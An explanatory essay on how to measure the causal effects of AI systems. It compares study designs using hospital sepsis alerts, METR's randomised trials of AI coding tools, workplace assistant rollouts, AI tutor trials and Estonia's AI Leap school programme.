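Stanford Hospital used the same index in four general medicine units and evaluated it without needing earlier records. A score of 65 sent an alert to the patient's nurse and doctor, who then met and went through a checklist. Patients who score 64 and 66 are almost equally sick, but only the latter trigger the alert. A regression discontinuity compares outcomes just below such a cut-off with outcomes just above it:

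effect = average outcome just above 65 − average outcome just below 65

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) applied this to 9,938 patients. For those above the cut-off score of 65, the risk of a combined outcome that included rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests was 10.4 percentage points lower. Long-term trends and seasons don't bias this comparison if patients on both sides came from the same months and nothing else changed at the cut-off. The result applies only to patients near the cut-off, so it is weak evidence about those who score 90.

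The outcome is harder to interpret. At RWJBarnabas, the alert summoned the rapid response team, so calls to the team rose. At Stanford, the alert first brought the nurse and doctor together, which may have made some calls unnecessary. A change in the number of calls doesn't by itself show that patients did better, and a combined outcome that includes calls partly measures how each hospital arranged its response.

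### TREWS and the alerts that doctors answered

Some studies compare patients within a hospital by how staff responded to an alert. In 2022, Adams and colleagues published one such study, of TREWS, a machine-learning sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University that asks a clinician to confirm whether the patient may have sepsis. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they got antibiotics. If a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's adjusted risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

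The trouble is that clinicians decided which alerts to confirm, and their reasons may also affect survival. Suppose that half the patients have typical symptoms, which doctors recognise quickly and treat successfully, and half have confusing ones. Suppose too that answering the alert makes no difference to anyone:

| | Typical symptoms | Confusing symptoms | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
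| Risk of death | 12% | 20% | 16% |
| Alerts confirmed promptly | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Deaths after prompt confirmation | 96 | 80 | 176 (14.7%) |
| Deaths without it | 24 | 120 | 144 (18.0%) |

Patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly have a death rate 3.3 points lower, about the same as in the TREWS study, although the confirmation saved nobody. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were, which would remove some of this difference. But hospital records don't fully capture how puzzling a patient seemed, or how many emergencies the doctor was dealing with that night. A busy doctor may answer the alert late and also be slow with everything else the patient needs.

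The bias could also go the other way. Doctors may respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death, which would hide a real benefit. So the study doesn't show that TREWS fails. Prompt treatment of sepsis may well explain much of the result, but nobody can tell how much.

The San Diego study included a similar comparison. Its model predicted that an example patient would receive antibiotics 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse chose to notify a doctor immediately, and 14.5 hours after arrival if the nurse suspected no infection. Boussina and colleagues think this may be one way the alert saved lives. But when a nurse suspects no infection, the patient often doesn't seem to need antibiotics yet, so most of that gap might exist without any alert.

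Even a perfectly adjusted comparison of this kind would estimate only the benefit of responding promptly to an alert. A hospital deciding whether to install TREWS needs to know how the system would affect all its patients, including those whose alerts nobody answers and those who get a false alarm.

### Which designs deserve the most trust?

Regression discontinuity is the most trustworthy design for patients near the cut-off, because a known rule determines who triggers the alert and staff can't easily influence it. Its estimate may not apply to other patients, so it is rarely enough to judge a whole system.

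For estimating the effect on all patients, a staggered rollout like Kaiser's is the strongest design. Sites still waiting for the system provide a comparison for the same months, and because sites start on many different dates, another change is unlikely to coincide with all of them. The next strongest is an interrupted time series with a good comparison series or synthetic control. It can detect events that affected everyone, but with only one start date, it can't separate the system's effect from that of anything else that changed at the adopting site that month. Without a comparison series, as in San Diego, the estimate depends entirely on projecting the earlier trend correctly.

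A plain comparison of averages before and after is weaker still, because it assumes that there was no trend to project. The weakest design compares people who responded to the system with people who didn't, because the groups can differ in doctors' judgement or users' motivation. A before-and-after study at least includes everyone. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* also ranks TREWS last of the three studies it could compare, rating its risk of bias as serious and that of Kaiser and San Diego as moderate.

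This ranking assumes studies of similar size and quality. Ten years of consistent records and a close comparison series would be better evidence than a staggered rollout across two hospitals that started a month apart. Kaiser drew lots for its first three hospitals. If it had done the same for the other 16, within any limits its installation teams faced, it would have had a stepped-wedge trial.

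## Why are general-purpose assistants harder to measure?

A sepsis alert is among the easiest AI systems to evaluate because the hospital knows when it went live, which staff can see it, which version is running and which outcome it is supposed to improve. Evaluators usually know none of these things about a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which people can use for almost any task. Assistants also affect many people who never use them.

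The most obvious problem is that general-purpose assistants have no clear start date. ChatGPT became available to the public in November 2022, and no randomly chosen group of schools or offices had to wait for it. People then adopted assistants gradually, while the tools kept changing. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports that the share of GitHub projects with activity from coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. An analyst could defend dating AI's arrival in software development to 2022, 2025 or several points in between, and an interrupted time series would give a different answer for each.

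A randomised trial doesn't need a start date, because its control group works over the same period as the group using AI. But people willing to work without AI have become hard to find.

### METR's two trials

METR, a non-profit organisation that studies what AI models can do, ran a trial of AI coding tools between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe how 16 developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Once a developer had described a task, the equivalent of a coin toss decided whether they could use AI for it. If they could, they were free to choose any tool, and most used a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour and measured:

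effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. If METR had not made the developers do some of their tasks without AI, it would have had only these estimates, all of which were wrong about the direction of the effect.

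The tasks done without AI were not entirely free of it, because developers could still use search engines, some of which have AI built in. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) notes that people in control groups without AI may also contaminate the comparison by using commercial AI tools after hours.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to test newer tools. Ten of the original developers took part along with 47 new ones, and together they submitted more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, give these results:

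| | Time per task with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the second set of results unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One held back tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

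A trial will underestimate how useful AI is if developers hold back the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand. AI makes no difference to five of them and halves the time for the other five, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer submits all of the first five but only two of the others, the trial will find a saving of 14%. The comparison is still fair for the seven tasks in the trial, but they don't represent the developer's work as a whole.

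Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This problem is worse because it happened after the coin toss and so affected only one side of the comparison. If developers gave up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds up these developers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, supports this. It estimates that AI saved 6% of the time across all tasks, but 12% on those where developers had expected it to help most, which are the kind they tended to hold back.

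The bias could be large. METR suggests that it is limited because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, but a few long tasks can account for many hours. If 90 tasks take 2 hours each by hand and 10 take 20 hours each, the 10 long ones make up more than half of the total hours.

METR cut pay from $150 an hour to $50 for the second trial, which probably made developers less willing to give up AI. METR believes that developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more, but it cut pay at the same time as the tools improved, so the data can't separate the two effects. With higher pay, METR might have kept more of its comparison group.

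The change from 19% longer to 18% shorter is also a before-and-after comparison, so it may not be due only to the improvement in the tools. The pay, the mix of projects and the developers' habits changed between the trials too. Still, the missing developers and tasks would tend to hide a benefit, so they can't easily explain why AI looked better the second time. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, and that seems right. The size of the change is much less certain, partly because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

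### What METR proposed instead

METR listed several other designs, each with a drawback. Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, might persuade more people to work without AI, but they would show less about everyday work. Giving every developer the same task would stop them from holding tasks back, but the task might not resemble their real work. METR could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person used AI for everything or for nothing. That would make developers less selective about which tasks they submit, but it would put off even more of them and require more participants to detect the same effect.

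METR also suggested questionnaires, data from developers' ordinary work, and tests of how well AI agents complete tasks alone, none of which requires a control group. But tests of agents working alone don't measure what happens when people use the agents, and the other two methods still require an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. Such estimates can be very wrong. In the first trial, developers' estimates of how much time AI saved them were off by 39 percentage points.

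In early 2026, METR used an AI model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task in 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff members working with Claude Code, a coding agent. The staff appeared to have worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without AI. Even if every estimate was correct, these figures could overstate the benefit, because some of the work might not have been worth doing by hand.

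### People change what they do

Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in one hour that would have taken 20 hours by hand. If the dashboard is worth only two hours of the researcher's time, they wouldn't have built it without AI, so the gain is one hour, not 19. Epoch AI, a research group, warns of a similar problem in its own estimates of the work that went into OpenAI's Codex. METR therefore asked 349 technical workers in a survey how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much faster they worked. The question about value is better, but people may find it even harder to answer accurately.

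The mix of tasks can shift quickly. Anthropic reports that over seven months, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing bugs fell by nearly half, while the estimated value of a typical task rose by about 25%. In a hospital, by contrast, a better sepsis alert doesn't bring in more difficult cases.

This can make a better assistant look worse. In an invented example from *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026), 100 people ask each of two models to draft a routine email. Both models produce a usable draft 90% of the time, but the newer model's drafts are more often excellent. People who get an excellent draft come back with a difficult request, while those who get a merely usable one come back with another routine one.

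| Second request | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Usable drafts for routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Usable drafts for difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Routine requests received | 80 | 10 |
| Difficult requests received | 10 | 80 |
| Usable drafts overall | 83.3% | 72.2% |

The new model is at least as good at both kinds of request, but its overall success rate is 11 points lower because people trust it with harder work. Li shows how to split this difference into two parts:

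difference in live use = difference on the same requests + effect of the change in requests

If the new model had received the old model's requests, it would have succeeded 87.8% of the time, 4.4 percentage points more often than the old model. The change in requests lowered its success rate by 15.6 points. A company that randomly assigned users to the two models and counted usable drafts might therefore keep the worse model. It could avoid this mistake by recording how difficult the requests were or by measuring whether people got more of their important work done.

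The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model could raise its success rate by steering people towards easy requests. If users have learned from an old model that certain requests never work, they may not try them on a new one, so a short trial would miss any improvement on those requests.

### Too many outcomes to list

Even if people's requests stayed the same, an evaluator would have to decide what to measure. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, mention students doing homework, professionals drafting reports, writers looking for ideas, people translating text and people seeking emotional support. These uses could affect grades, sales, loneliness and many other outcomes. An assistant might improve some of these while making others worse, so no single primary outcome can represent them all.

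Testing more outcomes helps, but it also produces more false positives. A standard correction for 1,000 outcomes is to divide the usual 5% significance level by 1,000, which means the trial needs about three times as many people to have an 80% chance of detecting any given effect. That is expensive but possible for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

Dilution is a bigger problem. Suppose 2% of people with access to an assistant ask it about their blood pressure, and its advice lowers theirs by 5 points. Across everyone with access, average blood pressure falls by only 0.1 points:

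average effect = share affected × effect on those people = 0.02 × 5 = 0.1

The number of people needed rises with the square of the dilution, so this trial would need 2,500 times as many as one in which everybody asked for the advice. Researchers could recruit only people with high blood pressure, but they would have to know in advance that this use mattered. A serious harm to one user in 10,000 could easily go unnoticed in a trial that measured average wellbeing, especially if nobody had thought to look for it.

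Benchmarks test models on standard tasks, so they don't fill this gap. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) points out that people phrase requests differently, interpret the answers differently and adapt the tools to their own work. It proposes large trials that record what people actually do with AI systems and what happens afterward. These trials could reveal outcomes to add to the list, but an evaluator would still need a comparison group or a baseline to show that the assistant caused them.

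### When the version tested is gone

A trial of an assistant can be out of date before its results appear. METR (2026) published an assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and one of Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later. METR considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, another recent model, on tasks with results that can be checked. A stepped-wedge trial like SCREEN, which lasted 21 months, could span many such changes.

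One product name can cover two models at once. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its safeguards sent some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that, on one test, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself, 17.6% for tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 and 22.0% overall. These figures imply that Opus 4.8 handled about 15% of the tasks. An evaluator who recorded only the product's name would not know which model produced each result.

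A trial of a model that has since been replaced is still evidence about that model, in that setting, with those users. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises against treating it as evidence about AI in general. A newer, more capable model may bring less benefit than the old one did, because it may write even more code for colleagues to review, or people may check its work less carefully because it is usually right. The old result is therefore not a reliable minimum. Findings about people may last longer than findings about models. METR found that developers misjudged how much time AI saved them, which is still a good reason to distrust such estimates, even though the tools they used are now outdated.

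One response is to define the treatment as access to whatever version is current. METR's first trial came close to this by letting developers choose their own tools. This definition suits an employer deciding whether to buy a subscription, because the subscription includes future updates. But the result is an average over versions. If an assistant saves 5% of working time for six months and 15% for the next six after an update, a year-long trial will find a saving of about 10%, which is accurate for the year but not for either version. The average also won't show how much the next version will save.

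Researchers can instead repeat the trial at intervals to see how the effect changes. For the results to be comparable, they would need to keep the pay, recruitment and definitions the same each time and find enough people willing to go without AI. METR's second trial had trouble with both requirements.

The third option is to keep an old version as a fixed reference. Fewer people should refuse, because nobody has to give up AI completely. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this approach that randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same piece of software run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

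That pilot used a single task, so the figure may not apply to other work. It also doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. In principle, researchers could estimate that by linking several such trials. If people work 1.8 times as fast with a new model as with its predecessor, and 1.5 times as fast with the predecessor as without AI, then they work 2.7 times as fast with the new model as without AI. But this works only if the tasks are comparable. The errors also build up. With a typical error of 20% in each trial, a chain of five would have a typical error of around 45%.

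The old version also has to remain available, and a supplier may withdraw it. An organisation could avoid this by using a model with downloadable weights as its reference, since it can keep a copy indefinitely. A fixed reference is probably the most practical of the three approaches for measuring progress between versions. But to measure what AI has changed overall, an organisation still needs some people without AI, or records from before people had it.

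### People who never use the assistant

Most of the methods in earlier sections assume that one person's outcome doesn't depend on whether someone else uses the system. Researchers call this the no-interference assumption, and it often fails for assistants. An effect on people who don't use the system is called a spillover.

Job applications are a simple example. Suppose 100 equally good candidates apply for 10 jobs, and an assistant makes an application more persuasive:

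| | Users hired | Non-users hired |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | – | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Half use AI | 7 of 50 (14%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| Everybody uses AI | 10 of 100 (10%) | – |

If chance decided which half used AI, a trial would find that it raised a candidate's chance of being hired by 8 percentage points. This is a correct estimate of the advantage that users have over non-users. But only half of it comes from users doing better than before. The other half comes from non-users doing worse, because their applications now look weak beside the others:

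14% − 6% = (14% − 10%) + (10% − 6%)

The overall effect on hiring is zero, since there are still only 10 jobs. Someone relying on the trial's 8-point gain would expect 8 more people in every 100 to find work if everybody had AI, but the number hired would not change. The overall effect might even be negative if polished applications made it harder for employers to tell who was good at the job, or if everyone had to spend more time applying.

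*Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) cites a 2006 paper by Sobel showing that a simple comparison of treated and untreated people mixes the direct effect of treatment with spillover, even when treatment is randomly assigned.

Researchers can measure the overall effect by comparing whole groups, as long as the spillovers stay inside each group. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by Chen and Stratton (2026), compares 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Developers produced more code with AI agents, but their colleagues took longer to review it and asked for more revisions, so the gains did not fully carry through to the company's software output. Comparing companies can still be misleading if those with AI take customers from those without it.

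For job applications, the group would have to be a whole labour market. A trial could give assistants to candidates in some towns and not in others, but many people apply for jobs in other towns, and candidates in every town can already use ChatGPT. If the market is a whole country, there may be no comparable group without AI. Researchers then have to use records from before assistants arrived, and they can't separate the effects of AI from those of a recession with those records alone.

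## Which study designs have been tried on general-purpose assistants?

Researchers have staggered access to assistants, randomised licences, offered help to some people and not others, and taken the tool away. Most got a comparison group by narrowing the question to one workplace, one course or one kind of task. In education, the Stanford SCALE Initiative's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 papers with causal evidence on generative AI in November, up from 20 in March. Five of the new studies looked at tools for students in US schools; the earlier review had found no such studies.

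### Staggered access at work

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that gave them an AI assistant at different times. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats. In a difference-in-differences analysis, access to it raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15%. Newer and less skilled agents improved in speed and quality. The best agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

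The company's software had logged the agents' chats long before the assistant arrived, so the baseline already existed. Each agent also had a known start date, and the job had an obvious outcome to measure. This made the tool more like a sepsis alert than like ChatGPT. The rollout also began before ChatGPT was released, so agents without the tool couldn't turn to a free public assistant. A company repeating the study today would struggle to keep its comparison group from using one.

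The order was not randomized, so the 15% estimate depends on the assumption of parallel trends. It also applies to only one narrow use of an early model. The study can't show what happens when workers can use an assistant for anything, or whether a company whose agents work 15% faster eventually employs fewer of them.

### Randomised licences

An employer with fewer licences than staff can assign them at random. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month experiment of this kind with 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Randomly chosen workers got Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into the programs they already used for email, documents and meetings. In the second half of the experiment, the 80% of them who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours. The researchers found no change in the number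 or mix of tasks people did.

The experiment may have found no change in tasks because it randomised individuals. One worker with a licence can answer email faster without asking anyone, but can't cancel a meeting that colleagues still want or redesign a shared process. A firm that gave everyone the assistant might reorganise its work, and this design can't measure how much that would add. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the product.

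A fifth of the workers with a licence did not use it. An intention-to-treat analysis includes them, comparing everyone who was offered the tool with everyone who wasn't. If the offer affects people only by getting them to use the tool, non-users dilute the average effect, as in the blood pressure example. For Copilot, two hours saved by each of the 80% who used it would average about 1.6 hours across everyone with a licence. The 1.6-hour figure is more useful to a firm deciding whether to buy licences for all its staff, because it will pay for the unused ones too.

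Comparing users with non-users, rather than the randomly assigned groups, loses the benefit of randomisation because people choose whether to use the tool. In data from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, students who said they used AI chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science than those who didn't. Andreas Schleicher, head of the OECD's education directorate, cautioned that this doesn't show that chatbots caused the gap, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report on AI in schools. The gap may exist because struggling students ask for more help.

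Low use makes an effect much harder to find. Suppose an assistant raises its users' test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a trial that randomises individuals would need the following numbers:

| Share of the offered group who use it | Average effect across that group | Students needed in total |
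|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 784 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1,225 |
| 40% | 0.08 | 4,900 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 19,600 |

Use of AI in the comparison group, a form of contamination, raises these numbers in the same way.

OpenAI used an intention-to-treat analysis in its trial of ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students through a problem instead of just answering it. The trial, described in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), included more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Two groups got different variants of study mode. A control group used Google Search, YouTube and similar sources, with Google's AI-generated summaries switched off. All the students took quizzes beforehand so that the researchers could adjust for prior knowledge.

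In microeconomics, students offered study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Study mode may help less in that subject, or students may have used it too little, because technical problems reduced the time they spent with it. OpenAI acknowledges that these early results don't show whether the gains last.

### Randomised offers of help

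Researchers can also randomise help that people didn't ask for. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this with 31,020 preprints, research papers posted online before formal review. For a random half, the authors received an email linking to a language model's comments on their paper, while the other authors received nothing.

Papers in the first group averaged 0.044 revisions over the next month, compared with 0.039 in the comparison group, a relative increase of 12.55% (p < 0.05). This is roughly 75 extra revisions among 15,542 papers. The figure includes authors who never opened the email, so the effect on those who read the comments was probably larger. But some authors may have revised their papers because they received an email, regardless of the comments in it. Wang and colleagues considered sending the comparison group an email without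 comments, but worried that people would dismiss it as spam. Revisions are also a process measure, and the experiment did not test whether the papers got better.

The increase was concentrated among less established researchers and those outside English-speaking countries. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that AI feedback can reduce inequality in science, which is plausible because those researchers may have fewer colleagues to ask for comments. But the evidence is weak. Papers from non-English-speaking countries had 0.007 more revisions with the feedback, while papers from English-speaking countries showed practically no change. If the two groups were about equal in size, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

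The experiment took place in early 2024, when language models were widely available but many scientists did not yet use them routinely. Wang and colleagues call this a "rare window for effective randomization", and their results show that the window was closing. They followed authors whose earlier abstracts contained no more than 10% AI-written text, according to detection software. Over the next year, the estimated share rose to 15.0% among authors who had received feedback and 14.2% among those who hadn't. Part of the rise is probably regression to the mean, because the software is imprecise and the researchers had selected authors with low readings. The rest suggests that scientists were adopting AI even without the feedback.

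### Encouraging people to use a tool they already have

Once everyone can use an assistant, researchers can still randomise encouragement, such as training, reminders or a free subscription. Nobody has to give anything up. The effect on the people whom the encouragement persuades is:

effect on the persuaded = difference in outcomes ÷ difference in use

Suppose 50% of students already use an assistant, and training a random group raises this to 70% in that group. If the trained group scores 1 point higher on average, the estimated effect on the students who used the assistant because of the training is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 points. Because use differs by 20 percentage points between the groups, the study needs 25 times as many people as it would if everyone in one group used the assistant and nobody in the other did.

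The calculation assumes that training changes scores only by changing who uses the assistant, which could easily be false. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes an experiment at Bocconi University in Italy in which more than 1,000 students worked on a realistic assignment. Access to ChatGPT improved the quality and coherence of their work. A separate exercise in causal reasoning made the work more original. A researcher who used a similar exercise to encourage ChatGPT use and credited ChatGPT with all of the improvement would overstate its effect.

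Even a sound encouragement study measures the assistant's effect only on people persuaded to use it, not on enthusiasts, who would use it anyway, or on people who would refuse it regardless. If the enthusiasts benefit most, the study's estimate will understate the effect AI has already had.

### Access by school or class

Randomising whole classes in a school avoids the problem of pupils sharing answers, but it requires more pupils because of the design effect. Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had very different results.

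| Trial | What students got | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Eight weeks with Google's Gemini tutor, led by teachers | Maths scores 0.26 standard deviations higher |
| Tennessee, 18 middle schools | Khan Academy, an online practice site, with an AI tutor | Small gains, much like those from Khan Academy without one |
| US university, 30 instructors | An AI tutor built into the course | Final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower |

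*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) reports a gain that would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, which is more than a typical year's progress there. Stronger pupils gained most, so the AI tutor may have widened the gap between pupils. Teachers led the sessions, so pupils did not have to decide for themselves to open the tutor. The result therefore applies to a programme of lessons with AI, and a school that only handed out accounts shouldn't expect the same gain.

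The Tennessee trial comes closer to testing that, but Oreopoulos and Low (August 2026) found in *One Click Away* that students rarely used the tutor. If only one student in ten had used it, even a gain for those students as large as Sierra Leone's would have raised the average by less than 0.03 standard deviations, too little to detect in a trial of 18 schools. The trial is therefore good evidence that making a tutor available does little when students ignore it, but weak evidence about what the tutor does for a student who uses it every week.

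*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) compared sections of the same course at the university. A drop of 0.37 standard deviations would take a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, by the newsletter writer L O L G O P (2026), reports that grades fell even among students who didn't use the tutor. If the tutor harmed only its users, researchers could divide the average effect by the share of students who used it to estimate the effect on users, but if non-users also did worse, something else about those sections must have differed. Instructors may have taught or graded differently because they expected the tutor to help, or students may have taken less part in class. With only 30 instructors, some of the gap could also come from chance differences between them.

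The three trials don't really contradict each other, because they tested different tools on students of different ages and took different steps to make sure the students used them. For the same reasons, a single figure for "the effect of AI tutors" would mean little.

### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia's AI Leap programme is much larger. It gives upper secondary students a learning app, based on ChatGPT, that asks them questions before it helps. For example, a student who wants an essay on the Greek gods first has to explain what the essay is for.

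The original plan, which Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025) set out, was to give about 20,000 students access on 1 September 2025. AI Leap's *For Whom and When?* describes the same first phase, covering grades 10 and 11. But Estonian schools had no legal basis for using AI apps in lessons until an amendment passed in December. According to a case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants, the rollout went as follows:

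| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Teachers got premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini |
| October to December 2025 | About 900 students tried the app |
| Late January 2026 | Students at all 154 upper secondary schools got access |
| March 2026 | 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of them used the app each week |

Estonia started all its upper secondary schools at once so that every student would have the same access. That is a respectable reason, but a staggered start would have allowed a comparison. If half the schools, chosen by lot, had started in January and the rest in September, researchers would have had a term of results from schools with and without access.

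Vocational schools did start a year later, in autumn 2026, but the delay wasn't randomly assigned. The programme's director, Ivo Visak, gave two reasons for it in Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026). The organisers were cautious because they didn't know how well the programme would go, and vocational schools had only recently moved to four-year courses with more general subjects. The second reason makes it harder to use these schools as a comparison group. The new courses may have been changing their students' results in general subjects, so we can't assume that the two kinds of school were on parallel trends.

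### What Estonia measured before students had access

Estonia has good records of how much students used AI before the app. *Student engagement with AI tools in learning* (2025) surveyed 15,631 students in 2024. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026) cites research from early that year in which 90% of upper secondary students had used AI for learning. Ten months later, 47% of teachers said they had never used AI in their work.

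These surveys provide a baseline for students' use of AI but not for their learning. Because students already had commercial tools, the programme also can't show how AI affects students who would otherwise have none. Visak describes the app as "a pedagogically guided alternative" to those tools. Even a perfect trial would therefore estimate the effect of offering a guided app to students who can use ordinary ChatGPT at home. That estimate would be useful to the ministry, but it would answer a narrower question than whether AI is good for education.

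The records for teachers are weaker. Visak (2026) presents surveys from autumn 2025 and spring 2026, but teachers had received their accounts in August, before the first survey. The delay over the law gave researchers an unplanned opportunity to test students between September and January, before the national release. By then, however, the teachers had been using AI for months, and their lessons may already have changed.

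The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI. It combines standardised tests with students' chat logs and tracks changes in motivation, persistence and study habits. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Apolitical's case study explains what the trial randomises. Because every school got the app at once, the trial might compare different versions of the app or different ways of using it. That could reveal a lot about how to design a tutor, but it wouldn't show whether Estonian students are better off with the app than without it.

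Low use could be a serious problem whatever the trial compares. About 3,800 students, or 19% of those eligible, used the app weekly in March. At that rate, by the earlier calculation, a trial would need about as many students as the whole programme has to detect a gain of 0.2 standard deviations among weekly users. Adjusting for test scores from before January would cut that number by about half if those scores correlated at 0.7 with later scores.

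Some schools also had access on paper but little in practice. In Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), a student who began as a sceptic and interviewed 33 people at five schools between February and April describes a wide gap between schools. At some, people did not know how to create an account or change a password. An analyst who used late January as the start date for every school would therefore be including schools where little had started in the average.

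### What Estonia has reported so far

Almost everything reported so far concerns use and opinion. The share of teachers who had activated their premium accounts rose from 59% in December to 71% in March. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* describes a survey in which 794 of 828 teachers (96%) said they used AI at work, far above the share with activated accounts. Some may have used other accounts, but teachers who like AI are also more likely to answer a survey about it. Of those surveyed, the 723 who estimated how much time AI saved them gave an average of 1.8 hours a week. The developers in METR's study were wrong even about whether AI saved them time, so this figure needs checking against records of how teachers spend their week.

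Students were less enthusiastic. They rated the app 3.07 out of 5 and gave it a net promoter score of −27.5, which means that far more of them were unlikely to recommend it than likely to. Only 182 students answered, about 2% of those with accounts, so these scores may not be typical. Apolitical reports that the roughly 900 students who tried the app in the autumn responded more favourably and liked being asked questions, though early testers tend to be unusually interested in what they are testing.

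Students might dislike the app because it makes them do the work, so a low rating doesn't mean it fails to teach. In its November 2026 report on the programme, OpenAI accepts that activations, use and satisfaction are not evidence of learning. Apolitical had expected the trial's findings by the end of the year, but that report contained no learning results.

### Tests before, during and after access

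For the Estonian study, OpenAI developed the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu and Stanford, and planned to study it with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months. The suite has two quite different kinds of measure.

One design gives students established tests of abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory before, during and after their access to an app. The scores from before access provide a full baseline, and those from during access can also show whether an early gain fades. But scores could rise without the app, because teenagers' thinking develops over several months at school and people tend to do better on a test they have taken before. To attribute a rise to the app, the study also needs a comparison group of students who take the same tests on the same dates without having the app.

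Students take these tests through ChatGPT, and someone who has used the app for three months may be more comfortable typing long answers into it than someone who hasn't. Part of any gain could therefore come from familiarity with the format. Giving a sample of students the same test on paper would show how much this matters.

The other measures come from students' conversations. Software picks out moments when a student seems to be learning, grades how well each one went, and tracks the student's persistence and planning over time. These measures can't have a baseline, because students have no conversations with the app before they get it, and students without the app have none either. The scores can show that one version of the app prompts more explanation than another, or that a student gives up less often in May than in February, but not that the student would have given up more often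 without AI.

These scores also depend on the app. If an update made ChatGPT ask more follow-up questions, students would write more replies, and the grading software might count the students as more persistent. Evaluators would have to log each update, keep the old conversations, and grade every conversation with the same version of the software.

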